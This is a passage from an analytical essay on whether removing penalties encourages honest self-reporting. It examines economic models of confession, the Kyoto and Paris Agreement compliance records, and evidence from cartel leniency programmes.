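In the basic model, examinations are always accurate, but Kaplow and Shavell later allow for mistakes. If inspectors overlook a quarter of the violations they examine, the average cost of silence in the running example falls from 20 to 15, and the confession penalty has to fall with it. If inspectors also find a tenth of the innocent people they examine guilty, an innocent person expects to lose 2, so committing the violation raises their expected loss by only 13.

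Errors weaken enforcement with or without self-reporting, but Kaplow and Shavell show that errors also increase the relative advantage of self-reporting. The authority has to examine more people to maintain deterrence, so each confession saves it more work. If the scheme works perfectly, every guilty person confesses, so the authority punishes only innocent people for false reports. Governments would therefore probably be reluctant to sign a treaty with a heavy penalty for lying. Kaplow and Shavell accept that errors can justify lower penalties.

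A party may also be unsure whether it has broken the rules. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that does not know that a chemical it uses is regulated. Treaty wording can leave governments similarly unsure, as when it was unclear whether the Soviet radars stood on the "periphery" of the country.

Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that it is in breach. Its expected loss from silence is then 10 instead of 20. If the treaty body imposes r only after confirming a breach, the government expects to lose half of r, but it bears the other losses from disclosure either way. If those other losses are 5, it will report only if r is at most 10, whereas a government that knew it was in breach would report if r were at most 15. Letting governments ask confidentially whether something counts as a breach would help, because they would lose less by raising the question.

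The opposite problem arises when violators know more than the authority about their chance of being caught. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason some people do not confess. An authority may set r at 20 because it detects a fifth of violators on average. A government that has hidden its breach unusually well may put its own risk at 2 per cent, so its expected penalty for staying silent is only 2. The offer will draw confessions from governments that expect inspectors to find them, but not from those with the best-hidden breaches. If confessing would bring the well-hidden government other losses of 5, the treaty would need a penalty of at least 250 for concealment to persuade it, even with no penalty for confessing. A national authority can raise fines until violators run out of money, but a treaty body can threaten only the penalties its members are willing to impose.

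### Will the authority keep inspecting?

The confession condition holds only if violators believe that the authority will investigate. But if every violator confesses, only innocent parties are left to examine, and the authority can find them guilty only by mistake. An authority with a tight budget then has reason to stop examining, and once violators expect it to stop, p falls to zero and they have no reason to confess. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this problem by letting the authority fix its rate of examination in advance.

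Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational Enforcement*, study an authority that cannot bind itself in this way. It deals with the same party repeatedly and can verify a breach only through costly inspections. The party's efforts affect its compliance but cannot guarantee it, and breaches tend to last for some time. In the best arrangement the authority can sustain, it inspects at predictable intervals. When the party reports a breach, the authority suspends inspections and fines the party until it returns to compliance. Confessing therefore spares the party inspections, and the fine keeps it from using the suspension to ignore the rules.

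Achim and Knoepfle also show that the authority would do better if it could commit to random inspections. That commitment is probably hard to make because outsiders can see when an inspector misses a scheduled visit, but cannot easily tell whether an inspector who stays home is following a random draw or saving money. A treaty could partly solve this by funding inspections several years ahead and having an outside body draw the dates.

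The quality of the evidence affects how much a treaty body gains by committing in advance to how it will treat confessions. Earlier economists had found that, in some models where people present evidence to a decision-maker, the decision-maker gains nothing by committing to a response beforehand. Silva showed that this result can fail when the evidence is not perfectly accurate. Treaty bodies often work with disputed measurements and incomplete records, so they should not assume that they lose nothing by waiting until a confession arrives to decide how to treat it.

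Silva (2019), in *If We Confess Our Sins*, reaches a more encouraging result for cases where an offence is suspected, the culprit is unknown, and at most one of the suspects is guilty. Under several assumptions about the authority's power to commit itself, the best scheme lets each suspect confess before the investigation in exchange for a reduced punishment. It does better than an ordinary trial because a credible confession also clears the other suspects. An unexplained plume of a banned gas might fit this description if no more than one country was responsible. Most treaty breaches do not, because one government's confession is little evidence of whether others are complying, and a government acting alone has no partner who might confess first, as a cartel member does.

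## How does the Paris Agreement apply the argument, and what have governments disclosed?

The UN's climate treaties provide a rough test of these ideas, because the Kyoto Protocol had penalties, the Paris Agreement has none, and many of the same ministries have reported under both. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets for industrialised countries and gave a committee the power to penalise those that missed them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country and lets each one choose its own target.

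### Kyoto's penalties

The Kyoto Protocol gave each country with a target an allowance of tradable units, one for each tonne of greenhouse gas it could emit. After each commitment period, a government had to "retire" enough units to cover its emissions by marking them as used in an official registry. Expert teams reviewed the figures. If a government did not resolve a serious problem they found, the problem went to the enforcement branch of the protocol's Compliance Committee.

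A country whose emissions exceeded its retired units faced three penalties. The branch took 1.3 tonnes off its next allowance for every tonne of excess, required a plan for returning to compliance, and barred it from selling units. A country that was 10 million tonnes over would lose 13 million tonnes from its next allowance. The system punished every country in breach, with no discount for governments that admitted it. By the economists' reasoning, a government that thought it could hide an excess should have done so.

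The UN climate secretariat, UNFCCC, lists twelve enforcement cases involving eleven countries. Most of the cases were about record-keeping. Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine, for instance, had failed to show that they could account for their emissions properly, according to Climate Litigation Database's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. Greece lost its trading rights on 17 April 2008 over weaknesses in its national reporting system, including a possible shortage of technical staff to produce figures on time. It submitted revised reports and plans in July and October and regained its rights on 13 November, according to the same source.

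Under the Kyoto Protocol, some countries lost trading rights for keeping poor emissions accounts, whatever their emissions were. That made an unreliable report expensive, especially for former communist countries, which had large surpluses of units to sell after their factories closed. Reviewers could also replace a doubtful figure with a cautious estimate that tended to count against the country. Kyoto therefore penalised bad reporting as well as high emissions, and Greece fixed its reporting system in seven months. But Greece's problem was weak administration, so we can learn little from its case about how a government that lied deliberately would have responded.

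Liechtenstein was penalized for an honest mistake. It held more than enough units to cover its emissions for 2013 to 2020, but it had retired none of them by the September 2023 deadline. The government blamed staff changes, lost knowledge and trouble getting into the registry. UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2025) still applied all three penalties, although Liechtenstein had no future allowance for the branch to reduce because there was no third commitment period. Liechtenstein retired the units on 9 September 2025 under a special arrangement. The next day, the branch closed the case, its last open one, and recommended that governments consider the committee's future, including whether to end it, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025).

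The Kyoto Protocol also had a facilitative branch, which was supposed to advise and assist governments. The secretariat lists only one matter brought before it. In 2006 South Africa complained, on behalf of developing countries, that fifteen industrialised countries were late with a progress report. The branch's members could not agree on whether to proceed against most of them, which shows that a soft procedure can fail for reasons unrelated to penalties.

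### Did the penalties drive Canada out?

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but its own published figures showed them well above that level. In December 2011 Peter Kent, the environment minister, announced that Canada would leave the Kyoto Protocol and said staying in would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, according to Wikipedia's *List of parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended.

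Canada's demanding Kyoto target probably did more to push it out of the protocol than the penalty for missing that target. People often cite the withdrawal as proof that penalties drive countries away, and it is the best example available. But Kent's figure of 14 billion dollars was mainly the cost of buying enough units from other countries to comply. The formal penalty was a deduction from a second-period allowance, and Canada had already said it would not take a second target. Japan and Russia also refused one but stayed in the protocol. Canada's governing party had opposed Kyoto for years, and the United States, Canada's largest trading partner, had never joined.

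Canada did not hide its excess emissions. Its government intended to leave Kyoto and so had little reason to hide them, and independent statisticians and campaigners would have made it difficult. None of the other cases described here centered on a deliberate lie either, although a lie that got past the reviewers would never have become a case. In the known cases, Kyoto's penalties led to corrections in several countries and may have contributed to one withdrawal, but there is no sign that they caused widespread concealment.

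### Where the non-punitive wording came from

The word "non-punitive" entered climate diplomacy several years before the Paris Agreement, in a dispute over checking the climate promises of large developing countries. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, the United States wanted international checks, above all on China, which regarded them as an intrusion. Governments agreed in Cancún a year later that developing countries would submit reports every two years, and that experts would examine them in a manner that was "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty". Rich countries had a separate, stricter review.

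In the Paris negotiations, the United States and the European Union wanted a single reporting system for all countries. China, India and several allies wanted to keep separate rules for developing countries, along with the protections they had won in Cancún. As a compromise, Article 13 of the Paris Agreement created a single system with flexibility for developing countries that lack capacity. It also extended the Cancún protections, which were meant to reassure countries such as China and India, to all countries, including developed ones such as Canada and Australia.

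The compliance committee in Article 15 was harder to agree on. Some developing countries wanted a body that could enforce rich countries' obligations but only assist poor countries, much as Kyoto had done. The European Union and many small island states supported a committee that would cover every country. The United States was wary of any strong committee. The Obama administration also needed an agreement that the president could join without a two-thirds Senate vote, which ruled out binding emissions targets and made penalties for missing them pointless. Negotiators settled on a short article that creates an expert committee and requires it to be "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive".

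Negotiators left out penalties for several reasons, including the hope of more honest reports. Concerns about sovereignty and the US Senate probably mattered more. The argument about disclosure may still be right, but the treaty's wording is poor evidence that anyone had tested it.

### From national plan to compliance committee

Under the Paris Agreement, each government must file a national plan every five years, officially called a nationally determined contribution, with a climate target it chooses itself. It must also adopt policies aimed at the target, but it has no legal duty to reach the target. A government that admits it will miss its target is therefore not admitting to a breach, which makes the agreement an unusual case for studying whether governments disclose their failures honestly.

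Governments also have to file a biennial transparency report with their emissions figures and an account of their progress. The first reports were due by 31 December 2024 and the second by 31 December 2026. The poorest countries and small island states can report when they choose, which leaves 119 parties that must meet these deadlines.

A team of experts then reviews the report. The team can ask for missing data, question a method and recommend improvements. Under the review guidelines, it may not make political judgements or assess whether a country's target is adequate. EnviroNews Nigeria, reporting on the first fifty reviews, repeats the official principle that the process should be "non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty". The country then goes through the round of written questions and live discussion with other governments that C2ES describes.

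The compliance committee has twelve members, chosen to represent different regions and groups of countries. C2ES lists four ways the committee can take up an issue. A government can refer itself, or the committee can act when documents are missing, look at serious inconsistencies in a report, or consider problems that affect many countries at once. In an individual government's case, the committee's powers depend on the kind of failure.

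| The problem | Can the committee take it up? |
|---|---|
| A missing plan or report, or failure to take part in the questioning by other governments | Yes, on its own initiative |
| Significant and persistent inconsistencies in a report | Only if the government consents |
| A projected failure to reach the target | Only if the government refers itself |
| A target that is too weak | No |

The consent rule is awkward for anyone worried about false reports, because a government that files a misleading report can decline to discuss it, whereas one that files nothing will get a letter. The rule is useful to a government that made an honest error and wants advice, but such a government would probably have agreed to a discussion anyway, so the rule makes the most difference for governments with something to hide.

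The committee has not yet reached the point of asking for consent. By July 2026 it had 43 final expert reviews to consider, but its members still had not agreed on how to tell whether an inconsistency was "significant and persistent", according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). Members had tried dividing the reviews among themselves at random for a first reading, and the secretariat had built a database of the issues that reviewers raised. Both steps are reasonable but late, because the second round of reports is due before the experts have finished reviewing the first.

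The argument for non-punitive reporting should work best for self-referral, where a government can bring its own failure to a committee that cannot punish it. The July report mentions no self-referrals, and its open cases all began with missing documents. One likely reason is that the committee has little to offer. It can talk to a government, direct it to funds run by other bodies, recommend an action plan and, where documents are missing, issue a formal finding of fact. It has no fund of its own, and it held its consultations by video because it could not pay for people to travel. In terms of the confession condition, the penalty for coming forward is zero and the reward is close to zero, so even a small embarrassment could keep a government away.

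### What governments have filed

Most governments missed the early-2025 deadline for new plans, and many missed the deadline for reports. The committee opened 208 cases during 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). That is more than the number of parties because a government can have separate cases for its plan and its report. The numbers then improved.

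| Number of parties | October 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed a new plan | 65 | 139 | 149 | 167 |
| Met the firm duty to report | 92 | 104 | 105 | no comparable figure |
| Answered other governments' questions | 3 | 12 | 49 | 80 |

The July column is the most reliable recent one. It shows 149 of 194 parties with new plans and 105 of 119 with all the required reports. The November totals come from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft prepared for the climate summit in Antalya. Governments never adopted the draft, which "failed to find consensus" (Stiell, 2026, *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*), for reasons with no obvious connection to the counts. The draft also gives a total of 140 first transparency reports, which appears to include the voluntary ones from poor countries and small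 islands.

About 88 per cent of the parties with a firm duty to report had met it by July 2026, which is a good rate for an environmental treaty. Rates in Raustiala's survey were often below half. But the reports had been due eighteen months earlier, and 14 parties still had not filed everything required.

Lack of capacity does not explain all of the lateness. Climate Action Network's *Rich countries are breaking their 1.5°C obligation* (2025) points out that the European Union failed to file its plan on time and that nine other members of the G20 group of large economies had not filed by the end of September 2025. The European Union has plenty of statisticians, but its governments were still arguing over how far to cut emissions by 2040. Because this disagreement caused the delay, rather than fear of a penalty, the absence of penalties did not prevent it.

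Reviews have not kept up with the reports. By mid-November 2026, experts had reviewed 112 of the 140 reports, and the next set was due in six weeks. Questioning by other governments is further behind. In July the committee expected 108 parties to still be waiting to take part after the November session. At 37 countries a session, they would need three more sessions, but only one is due before the second round begins at the end of 2027. A government with a weak report might reasonably expect few people to examine it closely, or expect them to do so only after the figures are out of date.

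### The argument over naming

As of March 2026, 28 parties had given the committee no information about their missing documents despite several reminders, according to UNFCCC's *PAICC 16 Meeting Report* (2026). The committee decided to write to each of them individually. It also discussed naming the parties that had not replied, but its members disagreed and postponed the decision.

By July the number was down to twelve governments, which had a plan, a report or both outstanding and had answered none of the committee's messages. Members disagreed about naming them again. They decided to invite the twelve to a consultation at the next meeting, on 1 to 4 September, and to discuss there whether to name them in the annual report in light of their responses. UNFCCC's *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) schedules the committee's review of a draft of that report for the same meeting.

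Anyone can use the public registry to work out which countries have not filed a plan, but outsiders cannot see which governments have ignored the letters. A government that is late but cooperative now looks the same to them as one that refuses to respond.

Naming the twelve would move the Paris Agreement slightly from punishing nobody towards punishing only governments that stay silent. The penalty would be mild, and any government could avoid it by answering a letter. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning supports penalizing silence in this way. However, some of the twelve may be at war or have one overworked official handling several treaties, and a rebuke would not solve either problem. Members may also worry that the committee would then name governments more readily for other failures, making governments more guarded with it in general. A compromise would be to check that the letters reached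 someone, then name only governments that also turn down the consultation.

The committee has been more protective of governments that reply. By October 2025, 63 parties had explained why their plans were late and seven had explained their missing reports. The committee published the reasons as an anonymous list, according to UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025). Anonymity makes it easier for a government to admit a problem such as losing its data team, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the explanations are true.

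### Did the reminders work?

The committee opened its cases and sent letters in 2025, and by March 2026 the number of parties without a new plan had fallen from 130 to 55. Defenders of the facilitative approach can cite this drop in its favor, and UNFCCC describes it as the committee seeing "firsthand the results of its work". The letters may have helped, but there are several reasons to doubt that they caused much of the change.

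The first is that governments like to bring a new plan to the annual climate summit, which took place in Belém in November 2025. The European Union files one plan for itself and its 27 member states, and it did so just before the summit. That plan accounts for 28 of the 75 parties added between October and March, more than a third. A letter from the committee is unlikely to have settled the dispute over Europe's 2040 target.

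The committee also wrote to every late government, so we cannot tell how many would have filed without a letter. The closest comparison is the previous round of plans, when the committee was new and had not opened cases on anything like this scale. UN summaries counted 75 parties with new or updated plans at the end of 2020 and 143 by October 2021, shortly before the Glasgow summit. The pandemic and the summit's postponement make the two rounds different, but the surge looks much the same with and without mass reminders.

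The evidence better supports the more modest claim that governments reply to individual letters. The committee received three responses about overdue documents between its October and March meetings. In March it decided to write to each silent government individually, and it received nineteen responses before the July meeting. The letters probably prompted some of these. But only ten more parties filed plans in that period, and according to the July report, some governments missed filing dates they had promised.

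Four governments discussed their difficulties with the committee in October 2025. By the following July, one had filed its plan and three cases were still open, while roughly two-thirds of the missing plans across all parties had arrived over the same period. This comparison doesn't show that talking to the committee slows governments down, because the ones that asked for a meeting were probably having the most trouble.

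The committee could learn much more about whether its letters prompt governments to file, with almost no extra effort. It could randomly split its next round of individual letters into two batches, send them a few months apart, and compare how many governments in each batch had filed before the second went out. With 45 missing plans, the comparison would detect only a large effect, but the committee's supporters believe the effect is large.

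### Have governments admitted that they will miss their targets?

Some governments have used their reports to disclose bad news, and this is more direct evidence of honesty than the fact that they filed a report. Canada's target is to cut emissions by 40 to 45 per cent from their 2005 level by 2030. In its first transparency report, the government projected a smaller cut, even after counting policies it had planned but not yet put in place. New Zealand promised that its net emissions in 2030 would be half its gross emissions in 2005. Its first report showed that cuts at home would not be enough, so the government would have to pay for reductions in other countries or miss the target.

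Both governments reported their shortfalls honestly, as supporters of non-punitive reporting would hope, but they disclosed nothing newly embarrassing. They already published projections under national climate laws, and domestic critics had been discussing the gaps for years. A more optimistic figure in the UN report would have contradicted what the same ministries were telling their parliaments. Missing the target also doesn't breach the Paris Agreement, so neither government had a treaty penalty to fear.

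Canada is an especially useful case because it has reported under both treaties. Its official figures showed that it was far over its target under Kyoto, when it faced a penalty, and they again show it off course under Paris, which has no penalty. Removing the penalty made no visible difference to its honesty. One country proves little, and Canada was on its way out of Kyoto, as we have seen. Still, the third premise requires this kind of before-and-after comparison, and this one does not support it. Domestic law and a free press seem to explain Canada's candour better.

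An admission of this kind has very little effect in the treaty's review. Experts can ask how a ministry produced its projection and recommend that it explain the method better, but they cannot tell it to cut emissions faster. The reporting guidelines prohibit using projections to assess a country's progress towards its target, unless the country has chosen a projection as its baseline. The compliance committee cannot decide on its own to open a case on the grounds that a government expects to fall short. Other governments can raise the gap in the questioning session, and the country has to answer, but no decision follows.

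The fourth premise is that honest reports let others help or let the parties correct the failure. Under the Paris Agreement, this mostly happens outside the formal process. For example, *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (Elliott, 2026) uses the reports to examine whether the largest economies are on track, a question official reviewers have to avoid. Journalists, courts and opposition parties can do the same. The system may turn out to have most of its effect this way, but this also exposes candid governments to criticism from people who never promised to be non-punitive.

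We cannot tell from these examples how many governments have manipulated a projection to avoid admitting a shortfall. An optimistic assumption about future car sales or forest growth can hide a small gap, and a reviewer who finds it may only be able to ask for a clearer explanation. Developing countries that say they lack capacity can leave projections out. The governments that have disclosed a gap are therefore a favourable sample, since they are mostly ones that would have found it difficult to lie about it.

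### Critics and defenders

*Transparency requirements under the Paris Agreement and their (un)likely impact on strengthening the ambition of nationally determined contributions* (Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts, 2020), published well before the first reports arrived, questions the assumption that reporting will lead governments to adopt stronger targets. Plans come in different forms, which makes them hard to compare, and reviewers cannot judge whether they are adequate. Pressure has to come from other governments and from campaigners, who may not have the time or inclination to read the reports. So far these doubts look about right. Governments have submitted reports and most are public, but the official process is slow and does not address the most important question, which is whether the plans are adequate.

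Van Deursen and Gupta (2024), in *Transparency is what states make of it*, focus more on whose failures become visible. Developed countries pressed mainly for information about everyone's emissions, while many developing countries wanted to know whether rich countries were delivering the money they had promised. The reporting system provides better information about emissions than about this funding.

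A government can avoid an uncomfortable disclosure without hiding anything if negotiators leave the duty to report vague enough. Developed countries must report every two years on the climate finance they expect to provide, and the committee can act if they don't. But the committee's records show that its members cannot agree on who counts as a developed country. Some would go by how a government describes itself in its transparency report, and others by a list attached to the 1992 climate convention. According to the UNFCCC, the disagreement was still open in July 2026, with the next finance reports due in December. Until members settle it, the committee cannot say with authority who has failed to report.

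Defenders reply that nearly every country would join only a softer treaty, and that regular reporting builds skills and habits that take years to produce results. Cogswell (2026), in *What the Paris Agreement Was Built to Do*, argues that the agreement remains vital to climate cooperation while accepting that it has limits. Stiell, who heads the UN climate secretariat, credits international cooperation with lowering expected warming from over 4°C to around 2.6°C if governments carry out all their current pledges. They may not, and cheap solar power also deserves some of the credit. The argument about habits is stronger. Twenty-eight of the poorest countries and small islands had filed transparency reports by July 2026, up from 17 the previous October, although they could choose when to file. They had no penalty to avoid, so they seem more likely to have been motivated by a wish to take part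 or hopes of funding.

I would give that last fact more weight than the claims about warming, because it bears directly on whether governments will report without being forced to. But it only concerns whether they submit reports, not what the reports contain.

The absence of penalties did not keep every country in the agreement. The United States filed its new plan in December 2024, under President Biden, and left in January 2026, under President Trump. It had also left in 2020 and rejoined the following year. It could have stayed, ignored the plan and missed its target with no consequence beyond letters. Canada also left a climate treaty, though that one had penalties. In both cases, a new government had come to power that objected to the commitment itself, and a gentler compliance committee would not have addressed that objection.

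## Do cartel leniency programmes support the argument?

No government in the climate cases confessed to a deliberate violation, so we can learn little from them about what would make a cheat come forward. Many companies that fix prices do confess. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, counted 338 applications for leniency in the European Commission's cartel decisions from 1996 to 2014. All the applicants had broken the law on purpose and tried to keep it secret.

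### From secret agreement to confession

Suppose three makers of lift cables secretly agree to raise their prices. This is a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. Customers notice the higher prices but cannot tell whether a cartel or more expensive steel caused them. Under a leniency programme, the first member to report the cartel and hand over evidence pays no fine. The other two face heavy fines, which in Britain can reach 10 per cent of a firm's worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026). Many authorities also give smaller discounts to firms that cooperate later.

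A firm can apply for leniency before the authority has opened an investigation (Type A) or afterwards (Type B). Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015) interviewed American defence lawyers for *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* to find out how a Type B application usually unfolds. Buyers might take suspicious price data to the US Department of Justice, which opens an investigation and typically serves legal demands for documents on all the firms on the same day. Each firm hires outside lawyers, who ask the department whether leniency is still available. If it is, the lawyers search the firm's records for evidence of a violation and report to the board, which decides whether to confess. The other firms' boards are making the same decision in the same weeks, and only the first firm to apply can receive leniency.

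A firm can reserve its place with a "marker" while it gathers evidence. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a senior US antitrust official, Daniel Glad, urged companies that year to ask for a marker before finishing their internal investigations.

A cartel member also has to consider that another member might confess. In the earlier example, a lone violator would lose 20 on average by staying silent and 25 by confessing, even with a full pardon, so it stayed silent. Now suppose it has a partner and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the partner will confess. By staying silent, it would lose 100 if the partner confesses and 20 on average otherwise, which gives an overall average of 28. Confessing first would still lose it only 25, so it should now confess if it can do so before its partner, even though the authority is no better at finding cartels than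 before.

The partner can make the same calculation. That makes it more likely to confess, which gives the first firm more reason to hurry. But Marx and colleagues point out that trust can also sustain itself. If each firm expects the others to stay quiet, silence may be the best choice for all of them, because the cartel's profits continue. A leniency programme makes a race to confess possible, but the members still need some reason to begin one.

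### How the policy spread

The US Department of Justice introduced the first leniency programme in 1978. In 1993 it began accepting confessions about cartels it already knew of, and made clear that employees who came forward with their firm would not be prosecuted. Applications then arrived at twenty times the earlier rate, according to *The future of leniency programmes*, an OECD background paper (Lapenta, 2023).

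That increase is impressive and often the first evidence people cite for leniency, but the department was also stepping up criminal prosecutions at the time. This made it more dangerous to stay silent, while leniency made it safer to confess. Harsher punishment does not always lead to more confessions. Australia introduced prison terms for cartel offences in 2009 and received fewer leniency applications over the next four years. Lapenta thinks the most likely explanation is that the threat of prison made existing cartels more stable, since members with more to lose may police one another more carefully.

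The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, started its own programme in 1996. In 2002 it promised full immunity to the first firm that brought evidence of a cartel before an investigation had begun. Of the 66 jurisdictions in the OECD's competition database, 61 have a leniency programme. Ireland was the latest to adopt one, in 2023.

### Do the programmes expose cartels or prevent them?

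The 2002 change in Europe is a fairly direct test of whether more firms confess when confessing is safer. Zhou found that the Commission received an application before starting its investigation in 24 per cent of the cartels it detected between 1996 and the reform, and that the rate nearly tripled afterwards. Zhou still found an increase in early applications after controlling for the state of the economy, other changes in policy and each firm's history. An earlier study of the same reform, by De, found no significant effect, so economists have not settled the size of the change. Still, this evidence supports the third premise, that removing a penalty removes the reason to hide, better than anything in the climate record does. However, the Commission removed the penalty only for firms that confessed, and continued to fine their partners that stayed silent.

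A leniency programme can produce more confessions without reducing the number of cartels. In *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, Motta and Polo (2002) used a model to show that leniency can encourage firms to form cartels, because the chance of a pardon lowers the expected penalty for breaking the law. The benefit of easier enforcement outweighs this effect in their model when an authority with limited resources designs the programme well. They also concluded that firms should be able to receive leniency for confessing after an investigation has started, which the US Department of Justice had allowed since 1993.

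Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tried to measure how leniency affects both the detection and the formation of cartels, using every US cartel indictment and similar charge over twenty years. Discoveries jumped immediately after the new leniency policy began, then quickly fell back to their earlier level. This pattern remained after Miller controlled for the business cycle, the antitrust division's budget and the size of fines. Miller interprets it to mean that leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones.

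Nobody can count the cartels that remain secret, so a fall in discoveries could mean either that there are fewer cartels or that the authority is finding a smaller share of them. Suppose there are 100 cartels and the authority finds 20 per cent of them each year. If leniency raises the detection rate to 30 per cent, discoveries rise from 20 to 30. If discoveries later fall back to 20, the rate may still be 30 per cent with only about 67 cartels left, which would be a great success. Or there may still be 100 cartels, but firms have learned to keep their partners quiet and the detection rate has dropped back to 20 per cent. Miller's model relies on the assumption that detected cartels are reasonably representative of all cartels, and Lapenta treats the finding about deterrence with caution for this reason.

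European evidence is less encouraging about deterrence. Brenner (2009), in *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program*, found that the Commission's 1996 programme shortened investigation and prosecution by about a year and a half, apparently because firms that confessed gave the authority better information. But Brenner did not find the changes in the number and length of detected cartels that would show the programme was breaking cartels up. The 1996 version was less generous than its successor, so this doesn't contradict Zhou, but it suggests that a programme can help prosecutors without deterring many cartels.

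Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because researchers can see every agreement. Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo had participants decide whether to form cartels under different enforcement rules. Without leniency, deterrence depended heavily on the probability of detection. With immunity for the first to report, the size of the fine mattered most, and a high fine strongly deterred cartels even when there was no chance of outside detection. The researchers attribute this to distrust, the fear that a partner would report first.

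The experiment shows that fear of one's partners can replace fear of the inspector, provided that a partner exists and the fine is large. Court records cannot isolate this effect. However, participants in a laboratory cartel play for small sums, and real managers may have known their co-conspirators for years.

### How much of it is spontaneous?

Most corporate leniency applications in the United States come after the Department of Justice has already opened an investigation. Lawyers whom Marx and colleagues interviewed estimated that 80 to 90 per cent were of this kind, known as Type B. The department keeps applicants' identities confidential, so this is an informed estimate by practitioners and not an official count, but it would have to be badly wrong for most confessions to be spontaneous. This suggests that the promise of lenient treatment is not the main reason firms confess, since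 most would then be expected to come forward before anyone suspected them.

The European evidence is more mixed. Zhou found that 54 per cent of applications came after the Commission had opened an investigation. But a review cited by Lapenta found that all but two of the investigations behind the Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017 started with an immunity applicant. Both findings can be true, because one early confession can start a case and several co-conspirators can then follow. The review makes European firms look more forthcoming than American ones, but some of the early confessions to the Commission were probably reactions to events in the United States. Marx and colleagues quote a 2007 estimate that in nearly half of the Commission's cases since 2000, a firm had already applied for leniency in the United States or did so at the same time.

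The race to confess is also weaker than officials and lawyers claim. Zhou found that applications from the same cartel were about 32 weeks apart on average, although half the gaps were shorter than 16 weeks. Gärtner and Zhou (2012), in *Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?*, examined sixteen years of Commission decisions and found that firms often applied long after their cartel had collapsed. By then they had no future cartel profits to protect, so confessing cost them much less.

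Zhou's most surprising result is that the start of an investigation raised the rate of applications in other markets where some of the same firms were colluding, but not in the market under investigation. Among applications from cartels with overlapping members, 44 per cent came within six months of a surprise inspection (a "dawn raid") in one of these related markets. One plausible reason is that an investigation makes detection more likely in both markets, but full immunity is easier to get in the one the authority has not yet investigated. Firms seem to confess when an investigation looks likely and they still have time to apply before it starts, as the confession condition predicts.

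### Why did applications fall?

Lapenta reports that leniency applications fell by 58 per cent in OECD countries between 2015 and 2021, and by 65 per cent across all 51 jurisdictions with complete data. Applications had already fallen by 42 per cent by 2019, before the pandemic made the decline worse.

More recent OECD figures show a partial recovery followed by another drop. They leave out the United States and cover a slightly different set of countries, so they do not exactly match Lapenta's. The table combines the yearly changes into an index, with 2015 set at 100.

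| Year | Leniency applications (2015 = 100) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | – |
| 2016 | 83 | −17% |
| 2017 | 75 | −10% |
| 2018 | 78 | +5% |
| 2019 | 67 | −14% |
| 2020 | 36 | −46% |
| 2021 | 41 | +12% |
| 2022 | 50 | +23% |
| 2023 | 79 | +58% |
| 2024 | 63 | −20% |

The most optimistic explanation is that leniency worked so well that few cartels were left to report. The OECD notes that authorities imposed some of the largest fines in history between 2016 and 2018, including those on European truck makers, and that these may have deterred firms from colluding. Lapenta finds this too optimistic, citing studies that suggest the share of cartels that escape detection is high and has been stable for decades. The timing also fits poorly, because cartels in Zhou's sources lasted about eight years on average, so many that existed in 2015 would still have been running years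 after the record fines. Bigger fines should have pushed those cartels to confess, making applications jump before any decline, as in Miller's American data, but applications fell almost from the start.

Another possibility is that authorities came to rely on confessions and stopped looking for cartels themselves. In economists' models of this, an authority with a fixed budget spends its time on leniency cases, because they come with evidence, and opens fewer investigations of its own. Firms then see less risk of being caught and have less reason to confess. In some versions of the model, the programme increases the number of cartels.

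Weaker detection probably explains some of the decline in leniency applications, but the OECD figures fit this explanation for only part of the period. Cartel investigations fell by about a third over the decade, while overall budgets rose and authorities took on more mergers and market studies. In 2020, when travel restrictions stopped inspectors from visiting offices, dawn raids fell by 64 per cent and applications by 46 per cent. The next year raids more than doubled, but applications rose by only 12 per cent. In 2023 applications rose by 58 per cent although raids fell by 13 per cent. Firms may react to inspections with a delay, or one large industry may have produced a cluster of confessions.

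Firms and their lawyers more often blame private damages claims. A leniency programme cancels the public fine, but customers who paid too much can still sue. A firm that confesses rarely appeals against the authority's decision, so the decision becomes final against that firm first, which makes it the easiest to sue.

Damages also raise the cost of silence, because a firm that hides and gets caught must pay them too. Suppose the fine is 100, the damages are 60 and the chance of detection is 20 per cent. Confessing costs the firm 60 in damages, while silence has an expected cost of 20 per cent of 160, or 32, so the firm stays quiet. If an investigation raises the chance of detection to 50 per cent, the expected cost of silence rises to 80 and the firm confesses. Damages should therefore discourage Type A confessions much more than Type B. This is a serious problem for an authority because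 Type A confessions are the ones that reveal cartels it knew nothing about.

The evidence on damages is suggestive at best. Lapenta looked at nine EU countries that had recently made it easier for victims to sue and found that leniency applications mostly fell afterwards. But in some of them the fall began before the law changed, and the United States saw a similar decline without any recent change in its damages rules. In a laboratory experiment by Bodnar and colleagues, which Lapenta describes, groups of three sellers could fix prices and then apply for leniency. When victims could sue, cartels lasted longer and applications fell noticeably, though the fall in applications was not statistically significant.

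Private claims can help expose cartels if victims sue without waiting for the authority to act, and Lapenta cites modelling in which this greater risk of detection strengthens the incentive to confess. However, claims that follow an official decision are more common, and these are the ones that penalise confessors.

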